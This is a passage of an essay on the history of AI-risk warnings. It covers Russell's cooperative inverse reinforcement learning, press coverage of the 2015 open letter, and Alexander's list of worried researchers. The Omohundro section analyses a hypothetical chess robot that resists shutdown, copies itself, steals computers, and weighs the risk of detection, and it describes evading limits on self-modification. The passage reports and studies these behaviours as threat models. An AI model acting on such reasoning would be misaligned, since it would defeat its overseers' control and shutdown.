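Russell had worked on a method for this, inverse reinforcement learning, since 1998, long before he was giving public warnings. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine receives a score and has to find the behaviour that maximises it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine watches someone's behaviour and works out what score that person seems to be trying to maximise. In Russell's usual example, a household robot sees its owner get out of bed, grind coffee beans and steam milk. It should conclude that the owner values coffee in the morning.

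The simple version of this method has an obvious flaw: a robot that watches someone make coffee could learn to want coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues fixed this by giving the robot the permanent objective of maximising the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. A less obvious flaw is that the method assumes the robot watches an expert who is just doing the task. Someone making coffee efficiently is not teaching well, because a good teacher would explain the steps and show the robot where to find more coffee, and a good pupil would ask questions.

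They therefore modeled the situation as a game between a human and a robot, who both receive the human's reward. Only the human knows what the reward depends on. The robot starts by assigning a probability to each possibility, and revises these probabilities as it watches the human. Both gain if the robot finds out, so it makes sense for the human to teach and the robot to learn, without either behavior being programmed in.

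Their example is a person who needs paperclips and staples but may prefer one to the other. She makes two items while a robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose that she values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. If she acts like an expert and does what is best for her at the time, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that she prefers staples but can't tell by how much, so it makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth only 1.00, but a robot that takes this as a sign of indifference makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 at first and gains 4.1 later. Acting like an expert is therefore not always the best way to show a machine what one wants. They prove this by working out the best strategies for this example.

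The group also ran simulations in which a robot had to learn which parts of a grid were valuable from one demonstrated path. An expert path goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about anywhere else. A teaching path visits other good spots too. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of values, the robot did better after the teaching path on every measure. Because the paths were computed, the simulations did not test whether real people would teach this well.

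The same idea would help the delivery robot. Suppose it knows that noise and accidents harm people by *cv*² points, but thinks *c* is equally likely to be 1 or 5. If it has to guess, it does best to use the average, 3, and travel at about 1.7, which is worth 8.3 points on average. If it asks first, it can travel at 5 when *c* is 1, which is worth 25 points, or at 1 when *c* is 5, which is worth 5. That averages 15, so asking is worthwhile as long as it uses up less than about 6.7 points. A robot like this also has some reason to leave its switch alone, because a person who reaches for the switch gives it information about *c*.

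All of this depends on what the robot considers possible at the start. If it is certain that speed does no harm, it will have no reason to ask, and it will dismiss the complaints as noise. In his Edge essay, Russell proposed giving machines very broad initial assumptions about human values and making them averse to risk. They would then talk at length with people and study human history and literature before doing anything serious. The proposal is appealing, but somebody still has to make the assumptions broad enough, and the same people may forget the same things as before.

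Hadfield-Menell and colleagues opened and closed their paper with Wiener's warning about putting the wrong purpose into a machine. They thought it best to design machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along", rather than to put in a specific purpose.

### What he admitted he had not solved

Russell acknowledged that people's behaviour is poor evidence of what they value, because people are "inconsistent, irrational, and weak-willed". A robot that watched a smoker who was trying to quit might conclude that he valued cigarettes above everything else. In the grid simulations, the robot learned best when it expected its teacher to be only fairly good at pursuing her own goals. If it expected perfection, too many different sets of values fitted the same path, and if it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing. The original game also assumed that people act rationally.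 *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, including Russell, 2018) showed how to relax that assumption, using a method that also solved larger versions of the game.

People also disagree about what is valuable. Russell suggested to Quanta Magazine that machines might do nothing where values conflict, but he admitted that this could be difficult. Doing nothing in those cases would rule out a great deal, since someone would probably object to almost anything a powerful machine might do. The 2016 paper avoided the problem by including only one human in its game. It also computed the best strategies as if people and robots could agree on a plan in advance, which the group called "clearly infeasible in reality".

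Russell wanted proof that a machine was aligned with human values, and he called the phrase "provably aligned" deliberately provocative because proof and human values seem not to go together. Alan Turing had shown that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, so if a machine could rewrite itself into any other program, nobody could prove that all its successors would be safe. A proof would be easier if the machine could rewrite itself only in limited ways, but Russell said that little was known about this. He also said "I don't know the answer yet" about whether a grasp of human values good enough for today's machines would still be good enough for far more intelligent ones.

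Russell gave two reasons for optimism. First, machines could learn human values from the enormous written and filmed record of what people do and what others think of it. He saw no reason why this should be harder than learning how the rest of the world works. Second, he expected companies to have a strong incentive to get it right, because people would stop buying household robots if one cooked the family cat when there was no food in the fridge. The incentive is real, but it works only for mistakes that customers can see and survive. It gives less protection against a machine that behaves well until it can do something irreversible, and companies have an equally strong incentive to sell their machines early.

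In July 2015 Russell gave an interview to the journal *Science*, *Artificial intelligence. Fears of an AI pioneer* (2015). One of his chief concerns was the danger of putting armed drones fully under the control of AI, which he had raised at a United Nations meeting in Geneva that April. This concern is mostly about what armies will do on purpose, so it counts less against the outsider claim. But he also compared people who said that superintelligence might never arrive to someone driving straight at a cliff and hoping to run out of petrol. Sophos News (2015) reported the comparison alongside the opinion of Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux operating system, that such fears were bad science fiction.

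Russell's analogy of driving toward a cliff assumes that success would be a disaster, which is the point in dispute. It is still effective as a reply to his colleagues, because researchers who spend their careers trying to build human-level AI can't comfortably say that there is no need to prepare because they will fail.

In 2014, Russell wrote on Edge that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research, and that such regulation seemed neither feasible nor sensible given the benefits. He wanted researchers to continue their work but change the field's goal, treating alignment as part of AI the way fusion researchers treat containment as part of fusion. In January 2015 he drafted an open letter along these lines, and thousands of people signed it.

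### A centre at Berkeley

On 29 August 2016 UC Berkeley announced the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), with Russell as its head, according to CHAI's *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, which had made the risks of advanced AI a priority that year and recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years. Russell already had $280,000 from the Pentagon's research agency, $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, and about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, which had published the open letter.

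Russell's concern predated the grant, which a sceptic could say gave him a financial interest in the danger. He had asked his question in a textbook twenty-two years earlier, and had explained the problem on Edge almost two years before the grant. A well-known AI professor in 2016 also had easier ways to raise money than warning that the field was heading for trouble.

In explaining the grant, Open Philanthropy (2016) wrote that Russell appeared more focused on these risks than "any comparably senior, mainstream academic of whom we are aware". This supports the *few* reading of the outsider claim, because a funder that was looking for eminent AI researchers worried about superintelligence, and had millions of dollars to give them, could not find another like him.

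Seven other professors from Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan joined the centre as co-investigators or collaborators. Their joining does not show that they feared extinction, because value alignment is also useful for much simpler machines. At the launch, Russell gave the example of a household robot that is told to clean the bath and does it very well, but uses the nearest piece of cloth, a white dress.

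## How newspapers turned researchers' warnings into celebrities' warnings

Many people who saw the article Russell co-wrote for The Independent in May 2014 must have thought Stephen Hawking had written it alone. The headline was Hawking's name followed by a quotation that ended "are we taking AI seriously enough?" The photograph showed Hawking, who in the caption "suggests we should take artificial intelligence more seriously". The line below the headline did credit "a group of leading scientists", but Russell's name came only in a note at the end, which was also the first indication that any of the authors worked on AI.

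The editors' choice is easy to understand, because Hawking was one of the most famous scientists alive and few readers would have heard of Russell. The other two authors were also physicists, so readers who took the article for a physicists' warning were mostly right. But they missed Russell, the one AI researcher among the four, whose involvement counted against the claim that the warnings came from outsiders.

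Specialists did much the same. The *AI Newsletter* (2015) of the University of Georgia's AI institute reviewed the recent warnings under headings such as "What Elon Musk Said". It named the article's four authors but discussed the article under "What Stephen Hawking Said". Russell had no heading, though Bostrom, Gates and Minsky did.

### A letter asking for more research

Many more practitioners backed the 2015 open letter. In early January, the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run organisation that tries to reduce existential risks, hosted about 70 researchers at a hotel in San Juan, Puerto Rico, to discuss AI safety. According to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the institute invited no reporters because it wanted the researchers to speak candidly, and it would not provide a complete guest list afterwards. It published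 the letter on 11 January. Russell had drafted it, with contributions from Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell.

Russell and colleagues wrote in the letter that AI research was progressing steadily and that its benefits could be huge, perhaps including the end of disease and poverty. They recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial". They did not mention superintelligence or extinction, and their most worrying phrase was "potential pitfalls". The sentence closest to Russell's own argument about objectives was "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

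A longer document on research priorities accompanied the letter. The University of Georgia newsletter, which called the letter "rather modest", noted that this document covered privacy, autonomous weapons and jobs, and discussed an intelligence explosion only at the end, with some scepticism.

Russell was first on the list of prominent signatories. The next four were also senior AI researchers, including Selman and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz. DeepMind's three founders were sixth to eighth. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, three pioneers of deep learning, were 11th to 13th. Musk was 37th and Hawking 46th, so a reporter reading from the top would have passed dozens of AI researchers before reaching either. Anyone could add a name online, and nearly 7,000 people had done so by the time *AI Magazine* printed the letter by Russell and colleagues in its winter 2015 issue.

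The organisers described the signers accurately. Galef announced on the institute's website, in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015), that "top AI researchers from industry and academia" had signed. The Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) counted over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) and began its list with Russell. It mentioned Hawking and Musk further down, among its own advisers.

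The BBC's *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* reversed this order, describing the signers as "scientists including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk". The reporter mentioned "AI experts" but named none, and credited the drafting to the institute, which "seeks to head off risks that could wipe out humanity". The report ended with Hawking's warning from the previous December, which was not in the letter. The headline was also misleading, because the signers had asked for more AI research and had not proposed to rein it in.

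Other journalists led with the famous names too. *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), a report on the science website Phys.org, named Hawking, Jaan Tallinn and Musk, then referred to "some of the top minds" at various universities and companies. Silicon Republic's *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal to keep AI from ending humanity* (2015) appeared below a picture of a Terminator robot.

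CNET's report credited AI experts with the letter but gave readers a poor idea of what they had signed. *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015) mentioned DeepMind's founders near the top, but it began with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", which was Statt's own invention.

Journalists and press officers seem to have chosen whichever names would interest their readers. The University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015) named two of the university's professors in the headline and mentioned Hawking and Musk only later. The names that interested a general audience were nearly always the celebrities'. The Future of Life Institute listed 13 outlets that had covered the letter, so a few reports can't show how common either fault was.

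On 15 January, Musk gave reporters a better reason to feature him by announcing a $10 million gift for research of the kind the letter had proposed. The campaign Stop Killer Robots then described him as one of the letter's principal signatories.

### Critics answer the celebrities

Earlier that week, Erik Sofge had written in Popular Science attacking the CNET and BBC headlines. He accused reporters of recycling quotations from Musk and Hawking on "a subject that is neither of their specialties" instead of interviewing anyone who had worked on the letter. This was a reasonable complaint about the BBC, and Sofge himself talked to Selman and to Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders.

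Sofge also acknowledged that some people in the AI community were "extremely concerned" about superintelligence. He said they were in the "extreme minority", which is the version of the outsider claim that says few insiders were worried. He gave no figures and named none of them, not even Russell, so his readers, like the BBC's, learned the names of two worried outsiders and no worried practitioners.

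When Musk announced his gift, Sofge added an update to his Popular Science article. He admitted he had underplayed the institute's interest in acting on superintelligence, then complained that journalists had another alarming quotation "from someone who isn't an AI researcher".

About two weeks later, in his article on Bill Gates, Sofge wrote that "genuine A.I. researchers" were not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them. That sentence left out the extremely concerned minority. In March he again contrasted Musk and Hawking with people who "actually work in AI". In *Fortune* the same month, Sherman described Gates, Hawking and Musk as "one camp" and contrasted them with his five reassuring voices.

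By then, researchers' concerns had reached the public indirectly. Russell wrote most of his warnings with or alongside other people, journalists attributed them to the most famous of those people, and critics replied that the famous people did not work on AI. That was true of Hawking and Musk, and it was a fair reply because both had also given their own warnings, which were much more alarming than the letter. But it was a mistake to treat an answer to Hawking and Musk as an answer to everyone who was worried.

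### What a signature was worth

Not everyone who signed the letter was worried, either. Selman told Sofge that its purpose was to calm the hysteria in the press and draw attention to nearer problems. For example, a mortgage company's software could break the law by digging too deeply into an applicant's data. He said people could worry about superintelligence too, but it was "not that big of a worry for us". He thought it deserved the attention of "a few people", who could try to define the problem. Krakovna said the institute had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible, and was alarmed that reporters had written almost entirely about superintelligence.

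Selman was describing his own reasons, and Russell's were different. The text was mild enough for people to sign it for opposite reasons. Someone who feared extinction could support research on making AI do what people want, and so could someone who thought the fear was silly and wanted to calm the public.

In an invented example, 200 out of 1,000 AI researchers fear a catastrophe. If 95 percent of them and 90 percent of the other 800 sign a mild letter, it gets 190 signatures from worried researchers and 720 from the rest. About 21 percent of the signers are worried, compared with 20 percent of all the researchers, so a reader can learn almost nothing about a researcher's fears from a signature. A letter that warned of extinction might attract 60 percent of the worried researchers and only 5 percent of the others. It would get just 160 signatures, but 120 of them, or three-quarters, would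 come from worried researchers.

The actual signers were just as mixed. Shane Legg, who had called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", was seventh on the list. Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious who told Popular Science that the field was "a long way away" from building anything the public needed to worry about, was ninth. George's co-founder Scott Phoenix, LeCun and Bengio also signed, so all four people Sofge interviewed for his article about Gates had signed the letter. Horvitz, who did not expect people to lose control, was third. Ryan Calo, who repeated the outsider claim two years later, signed too.

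None of them was being inconsistent. In an informal email survey by the University of Georgia institute, 9 of the 11 current and former faculty members who replied did not expect AI to threaten human existence, but 7 of the 11 thought it worthwhile to fund research into its possible harms, so at least five must have held both opinions. Eleven people at one university can't represent the whole field, but their replies show how easily a person can hold both.

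The signatures are evidence against the claim that there was nothing useful to work on yet, because the signers agreed that there were "concrete research directions that can be pursued today". Andrew Ng thought it was too early for productive work on preventing evil AI, though he might well have supported research on privacy or reliability.

Selman's example also shows that he and Russell agreed more than the coverage suggested. He said researchers should make sure machines given high-level goals do not achieve them by doing "something dramatically different than you could anticipate". Wiener had worried about the same thing in 1960. In Sofge's summary, Selman was worried about faulty or over-eager algorithms, not rebellious ones, but Russell was not worried about rebellious ones either. The two men disagreed mainly about how powerful such machines would become.

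Selman doubted that a machine could suddenly make itself far more intelligent because, he said, many problems become harder so fast that even enormous resources make little difference. For instance, a program that has to check every combination of *n* yes-or-no choices must go through 2ⁿ of them, so a computer a million times as fast can handle only about 20 more choices. If designing better machines is like this, difficulty grows faster than ability and Good's intelligence explosion stops. This is a good objection to the idea that faster computers are enough. But engineers rarely design things by checking every combination, and a machine might do much better than people without doing so either.

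He added that people who had worked in the area for 20 or 30 years understood this problem better than newcomers did. This applies the *ignorance* reading within the field, to newcomers instead of outsiders. It fits Russell poorly, since he had been publishing AI research since the 1980s.

### Why researchers pushed back

Some researchers objected to the alarm because they thought the danger was remote. LeCun told Sofge that human-level AI was so difficult to achieve that superintelligence was not worth considering for the foreseeable future. Jeff Hawkins, co-founder of the machine intelligence company Numenta, argued in a passage quoted in *Fortune* that there would be no intelligence explosion, and that people could "easily change direction" if a new threat appeared. If they could, there was no need to prepare early, but Wiener and Russell had both argued that people might not notice such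 a threat in time.

Other researchers thought the alarm distracted people from problems that already existed. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University whom Sherman quoted, worried about trading programs crashing the economy, power grids overreacting to fluctuations, and biases that kept minorities out of the field. He called predictions of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" unrealistic. They probably were, but Russell had also rejected the idea that machines would spontaneously turn evil.

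Bengio told Sofge that "what people in my field do worry about is the fear-mongering". He was mostly concerned that it would harm the field by driving away investors and students and provoking attacks on researchers. George thought researchers had an obligation to teach the public the difference between "Hollywood and reality".

Older researchers had seen the field lose funding during past "AI winters", after researchers promised more than they could deliver. Vassilis Galanos's *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk* describes people in symbolic AI, the tradition of programming machines with explicit symbols and rules, as wary for this reason. Talk of superintelligence could do similar damage, even when meant as a warning, because it also encourages people to expect very powerful machines soon.

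Investors did not seem frightened in early 2015. Sofge himself reported that as many as 170 startups were pursuing AI that January, and Musk's fears had just led him to give the field $10 million. But Bengio could not have known that this would last, and losing money was only one of his concerns.

If LeCun's and Hawkins's reasons were right, there was little to fear, but Bengio's would apply even if the danger were real, because a warning can scare investors whether or not it is true. Bengio's reasons would also give a worried researcher a motive to keep quiet in public, so the field's silence is weaker evidence that its members were calm. Nothing suggests that Bengio was hiding any worry in 2015, and when he changed his mind years later, he said so openly.

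### What studies of the coverage measured

Several researchers have analysed how the press covered AI in these years, but most of them studied what articles were about and how optimistic they were. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) examined 30 years of *The New York Times* and found that discussion of AI had increased sharply since 2009 and was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although worries about losing control had grown. Horvitz was the Microsoft researcher who had signed the letter. *From Skynet to Siri* (Obozintsev, 2018) coded 64 American news stories from 2007 to 2017 and found that 21 presented AI as a Pandora's box or a Frankenstein's monster. Obozintsev warned that the two coders' agreement on this category may have been partly due to chance.

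*Reading risk in online news articles about artificial intelligence* (Jones, 2015) is the study closest in time to the article in The Independent. Jones collected 340 articles that four newspapers in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States published online in 2014, and closely analysed 105. The most common theme was competition, especially in war and over jobs. Jones did not count who gave the warnings.

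*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) recorded whom journalists cited in a sample of 399 articles from five newspapers between 2009 and 2018. Of these articles, 64.7 percent cited someone from business and 29.1 percent cited a scientist. The study had a separate category for celebrities but published no figure for it, and did not report who was cited in articles about threats. Only about 34 of the 399 articles came from 2014 and 2015, going by the paper's percentages.

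The best evidence about how journalists choose researchers comes from Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*. They searched 114 news outlets for the names of the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. In each country, ten people received at least 70 percent of the mentions, and more than half received none. The number of mentions had no significant relation to how often other academics cited someone's work, but people with ties to industry were mentioned far more often. Some journalists admitted in interviews that they reused quotations from other articles, so a person who appeared in one story was likely to appear in more.

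This supports Sofge's complaint about recycled quotations and helps explain why a journalist might overlook a worried professor. But Brennen and colleagues looked only at academics, so they could not compare Russell with Musk. An earlier study by the same group found that 12 percent of articles in six British outlets mentioned Musk, according to the Oxford Martin School's summary, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). That study covered eight months of reporting some years after the letter, and an article that mentioned Musk did not necessarily quote a warning from him.

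Two accounts examine who gave the warnings, but neither is a count. Galanos (2018), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, traced public statements by prestigious people from other fields between 2014 and 2018, and noted "the overall absence of experts in these debates". But researchers could be absent from the public debate whether or not they were worried. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, informally surveyed about 200 British newspaper articles published since 2007. The names that recurred were the astronomer Martin Rees, Nick Bostrom and, from 2015, Musk, none of whom was an AI researcher. But she searched for the phrase "existential risk", which Rees and Bostrom used constantly and many AI researchers did not.

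None of these studies measured how often the press in 2014 and 2015 credited a researcher's warning to a celebrity. The claim that this practice helped hide the worried practitioners is therefore based on individual cases, such as the article in The Independent and the BBC's report on the letter. Anyone counting such cases would also have to decide who was an expert, which is easy to get wrong. For example, Jones attributes the remark about "summoning the demon" to "one expert", although it was almost certainly Musk's.

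## The 2015 list of worried researchers, and who counted as one

In May 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander listed AI researchers who took superintelligence seriously, which most reporters had not done. He had been interested in the danger since about 2007, when, as he recalled on Slate Star Codex, people told him to come back once someone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed in it. After Hawking, Musk and Gates spoke up, people told him that no real experts agreed with them. He wrote the list to answer that objection.

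Alexander said he would include only full professors at good universities with many highly cited papers, and respected scientists at big companies. They had to work on AI and machine learning and have made several strong statements about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI". A singularity is a burst of machine-driven progress too fast for people to follow. The conditions about jobs and papers are fair, but the one about statements is looser than he needed, because someone who expected superintelligence by 2040 and looked forward to it could qualify.

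Alexander profiled twelve people, including Russell, Legg, Turing and Good. The other eight held quite different opinions. Alexander left out Wiener and added a note to look into Minsky.

| Researcher | Work in AI | What the quoted words amount to |
|---|---|---|
| David McAllester | Machine learning and planning; influenced the chess computer Deep Blue | Warning |
| Steve Omohundro | Machine vision, lip-reading robots | Warning |
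| Murray Shanahan | Robotics and logic | Warning, in a bookseller's words |
| Marcus Hutter | Mathematical theory of intelligent agents | Forecast of great change |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | Neural networks | Forecast, with some sympathy for the warnings |
| Andrew Davison | Robot vision | Forecast of great change |
| Hans Moravec | Robotics | Welcome for machines as successors |
| Richard Sutton | Reinforcement learning | Welcome, with a warning attached |

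Omohundro and Moravec do not strictly meet Alexander's conditions, since both were former professors. Omohundro ran a think tank and Moravec had founded a robotics company. But both had clearly worked on AI.

### Warnings, forecasts and welcomes

McAllester told a Pittsburgh newspaper that machines would inevitably learn to design better versions of themselves, and called this an "incredibly dangerous scenario". He was calmer on his own blog, where he wrote that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive and recalled John McCarthy's estimate of five to five hundred years. He expected the first such machines to be safe, so that researchers could use them to test ways of keeping later ones friendly. This would work only if what researchers learned from the early machines still applied to more capable ones.

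The evidence for Shanahan is weaker. Alexander quoted Amazon's description of Shanahan's book, which was due out that August. The description called the singularity "both an existential threat to humanity and an existential opportunity". It probably reflects the book, but publishers write these descriptions to sell copies.

Davison's entry came from his own web page, *Singularity Indicators*. He wrote that he had taken the singularity very seriously since 2006, and that superhuman AI might change the world utterly within 20 or 30 years. He placed himself outside "the super-optimistic camp" but otherwise declined to say whether the change would be good or bad. He also apologised for "going out on a limb" in the proper scientific circles he hoped he belonged to. Russell, in a passage Alexander quotes, said that senior people who had never shown concern in public were starting to take the issue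 seriously in private. Their private views can't be checked, but Davison's apology suggests why they might not have voiced them publicly.

Alexander could have made a stronger case for including Hutter. He quoted a forecast from *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) that the value of an individual life would suddenly drop. The forecast is less ominous in context, because Hutter was mainly discussing people who exist as software. Anyone could copy them easily, and a person with a backup from yesterday could take up dangerous sports.

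In a more alarming passage earlier in the paper, Hutter distinguished two ways that computing power might explode. In an inward explosion, machines turn a fixed amount of matter into ever more efficient computers. People outside soon cannot understand what is going on, but they can watch from a safe distance. In an outward explosion, the machines turn more and more matter into computers. People then have to compete with the machines for resources and, being less intelligent, can probably only flee. Eventually the machines expand too fast for anyone to escape, "ending or converting the outsiders' existence".

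That describes human extinction, or something close to it, and a practitioner wrote it three years before Sofge's article. But near the end of the paper, Hutter wrote that he had considered only which futures were plausible, not which were desirable. His paper shows that a leading theorist thought such an outcome possible, but it is weaker evidence that he was worried. By 2018, when he co-wrote *AGI Safety Literature Review*, he was treating control as a problem, because a machine that thought much faster than people would be very hard to control.

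Schmidhuber told Reddit users that Russell's concerns seemed reasonable, then explained why they might be hard to act on. He had designed a theoretical program called a Gödel machine, which can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change will help it achieve its original goal. Its designers therefore have one chance, at the start, to give it the right goal. But other people can build the same machine and give it a different one. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, an interview for LessWrong, he said that attempts to ensure that all AIs are provably friendly "seem doomed". He said the machines would compete, and the survivors would decide in hindsight which values had been good.

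Russell wanted to know how to give a machine the right objective. Schmidhuber pointed out that even a complete answer would protect people only if everyone used it, or if the machines with good objectives won. He did not sound distressed. When the interviewer asked how likely badly done AI was to wipe out humanity, he replied, "Low for the next few months."

Moravec's entry also relied on a bookseller. According to Amazon's description of his book *Robot*, he expected machines to match people by 2040 and surpass them by 2050, and he embraced the prospect because he regarded intelligent robots as humanity's evolutionary heirs. This makes him an odd counterexample to Popular Science's claim that AI researchers were not worried. He wasn't worried either, but he expected machines to take people's place in the world, while a reader of that claim would naturally assume that researchers expected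 little to change.

Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, came closer to a warning. Alexander quoted from Sutton's talk at a Future of Life Institute conference. The surviving slides, titled *Creating Human-level AI*, include the line "If we make super-intelligent slaves, then we will have super-intelligent adversaries". But Sutton thought the danger came from trying to control the machines, and he complained that many people in the room were "trying to make slavery work". He wanted people to share power with AIs, and his first step was "Lose your sense of entitlement", a line Alexander left out. Alexander also quoted Sutton as saying that AIs "will not be under our control", but the slide reads "will not all be under our control". Sutton may have dropped "all" when he spoke, but the word matters because many people who are not worried about AI would agree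 that some machines will escape control.

Sutton's comparison has the same weakness as Wiener's remarks about Greek slaves. Sutton defined a slave as someone who works for another against their will, so his comparison assumes that the machine has a will before anyone gives it a purpose. Still, he did not think a good outcome was automatic, and he called for social, legal, political and cultural arrangements to ensure one.

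In February 2016 he still wrote, in the abstract for a talk at the University of British Columbia, that superintelligence was not imminent but might well arrive within his audience's lifetimes. He has since grown more welcoming of it. At a Toronto event described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he suggested that AIs might become our "successors" and that people should not resist their rise. In September 2025, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he predicted that power would naturally flow to the most intelligent agents.

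Of the eight, three gave warnings, one of them through a blurb. Three made forecasts that a reader could find frightening, and two were broadly in favour. The list therefore provides several counterexamples to the claim that no researchers were worried. It is less useful for showing how many feared a catastrophe, because Alexander also counted people who expected an enormous change and did not want to prevent it.

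Alexander also did not want readers to imagine two hostile camps. He pointed out that LeCun, probably the best-known sceptic, had said that people should think about even a very unlikely and distant AI uprising and set up ethics panels, as biologists did before genetic engineering became common. Horvitz had told American public radio that the stakes were high enough to justify some work on unlikely scenarios, and his colleagues were asking how to build an off switch for a computer that can redesign itself. Viktoriya Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute was encouraged, and concluded in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (2015) that AI researchers agree that "hype is bad and research into potential risks is good".

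This makes the dispute sound smaller than it was. LeCun added that there was "quite a bit of time", and much of his disagreement with Legg was about whether that was true. Alexander acknowledged this near the end of his post. He thought the serious disagreement was about whether AI might improve so suddenly that people would have to prepare beforehand, and he saw little evidence that most researchers with opinions on the subject had understood that possibility.

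### The chess robot

Omohundro had the most developed technical argument of the eight. He presented it to other AI researchers in Memphis on 3 March 2008, at a workshop following the first conference on artificial general intelligence. The roboticist Ron Arkin had ended a talk on the ethics of military robots by suggesting that some listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines. Omohundro replied that a chess machine could be dangerous too. Unless its designers were very careful, he said, it would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" and would resist being turned off, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources (*AGI-08 Talk*, 2009, a transcript he later posted).

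He defined an intelligent system as one that has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it. The definition applied whatever the goal was, and whether the system was a neural network or a set of logical rules. He then asked which actions would help with almost any goal.

One drive Omohundro described is self-improvement. A chess robot that makes its own software more efficient will play better chess from then on, so it has a strong reason to make the change. But a careless change might alter its goal, and it would then pursue something else. For example, if a robot that loves books somehow acquired the goal of burning them, it would do terribly by its present standards. Omohundro therefore expected such systems to study themselves closely, state their goals explicitly and protect those goals from change.

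Omohundro also expected self-improving machines to become more consistent. Suppose a robot prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If it will pay $50 for each move to a city it prefers, it can spend $150 and end up where it started. Competitors can keep exploiting it until it runs out of money. People and animals are inconsistent too, but they face pressure to remove only the inconsistencies that a rival has discovered. A machine that can inspect its own design could look for all of its inconsistencies in advance. Economists have proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent nobody can exploit in this way behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. Omohundro thought self-improving machines would approach that ideal.

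Self-protection and the pursuit of resources, the two tendencies that Russell later cited, follow more directly from a robot's goal. A chess robot can't win games while it is switched off, and it wins more games if it has more computers. Its goal doesn't include avoiding harm to people while getting the computers.

Omohundro thought it was hopeless to try to stop AI systems from improving themselves. If designers stopped a machine from editing its own code, it would treat the restriction as another problem to solve. If they made it dislike changing itself, it might build a second machine to do the forbidden work. He wanted designers to concentrate instead on what the systems would do after improving themselves.

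He mentioned exceptions to his rule about protecting goals. A machine might delete part of a goal that it never expected to need, if storing it took a lot of resources. It might also make itself vengeful and show this to its rivals so that they would leave it alone. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds exceptions to the rule about resources, such as a machine whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

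Those are peculiar goals, and a critic could reasonably dismiss them. Modest goals are a bigger problem for the argument. In an invented example, one robot is built to win as many games as it can. It will win 1,000 with its own computer and 2,000 if it steals a second one, but stealing carries a 2 percent chance that its owners will catch it and switch it off before it wins any. Stealing gives it 1,960 wins on average, so it steals. Another robot only has to win one game. It has a 99 percent chance with its own computer, and a second one would raise this to 99.9 percent. The same risk of being caught would reduce its chance to about 97.9 percent if it stole, so it doesn't.

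The second robot is safe only while stealing is risky. If it becomes so good at avoiding detection that the risk falls to 0.1 percent, stealing gives it a 99.8 percent chance of winning, and it steals too. A modest goal therefore helps, but less so as the machine becomes more capable, which supports Omohundro's decision to limit his claim to "sufficiently powerful" systems.

Omohundro's (2008) argument about consistency proves less than he seems to have thought. It shows that a machine nobody can exploit acts as if it were maximising something, but not what it maximises. A robot that values obeying its operators more than any number of chess games could be perfectly consistent, and it would let them switch it off. Whether designers can build such a robot is a separate question. *The Basic AI Drives* allows for the possibility, since it defines the drives as tendencies that would be present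 "unless explicitly counteracted", so the argument is best read as a reason to expect trouble by default.

### Who was a real researcher?

Davison is a counterexample to the possible objection that these people were worried but were the wrong sort of researcher. Sofge had defined "genuine" researchers as those who struggle to make systems work at all, and Davison clearly fits that definition. On his Imperial College page, he describes methods that let a robot with a single ordinary camera map its surroundings and track its own position in real time.

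Selman had suggested that people with 20 or 30 years in the area understood the difficulty of scaling better than newcomers did. But Schmidhuber, who had been publishing on self-improving programs since 1987, had that experience and knew the difficulty in detail. He relied partly on an algorithm that is theoretically almost as fast as the best possible program, apart from a fixed delay. In the LessWrong interview he admitted that this "ominous constant slowdown" was too large to ignore for many real problems. He still thought it likely that, in the next few decades, a machine could go from roughly human intelligence to far beyond it in hours or days. He may well have been overconfident, since he also said some of his own work was almost there.

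Wiener is easier to exclude. John McCarthy named the field partly to avoid having to argue with Wiener or accept him as a guru, but also for a scientific reason. In *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1989) wrote that he wanted "to escape association with 'cybernetics'" because he thought its concentration on analog feedback was misguided. He thought the key to AI was programming computers instead of building special machines, and Wiener had not thought in those terms.

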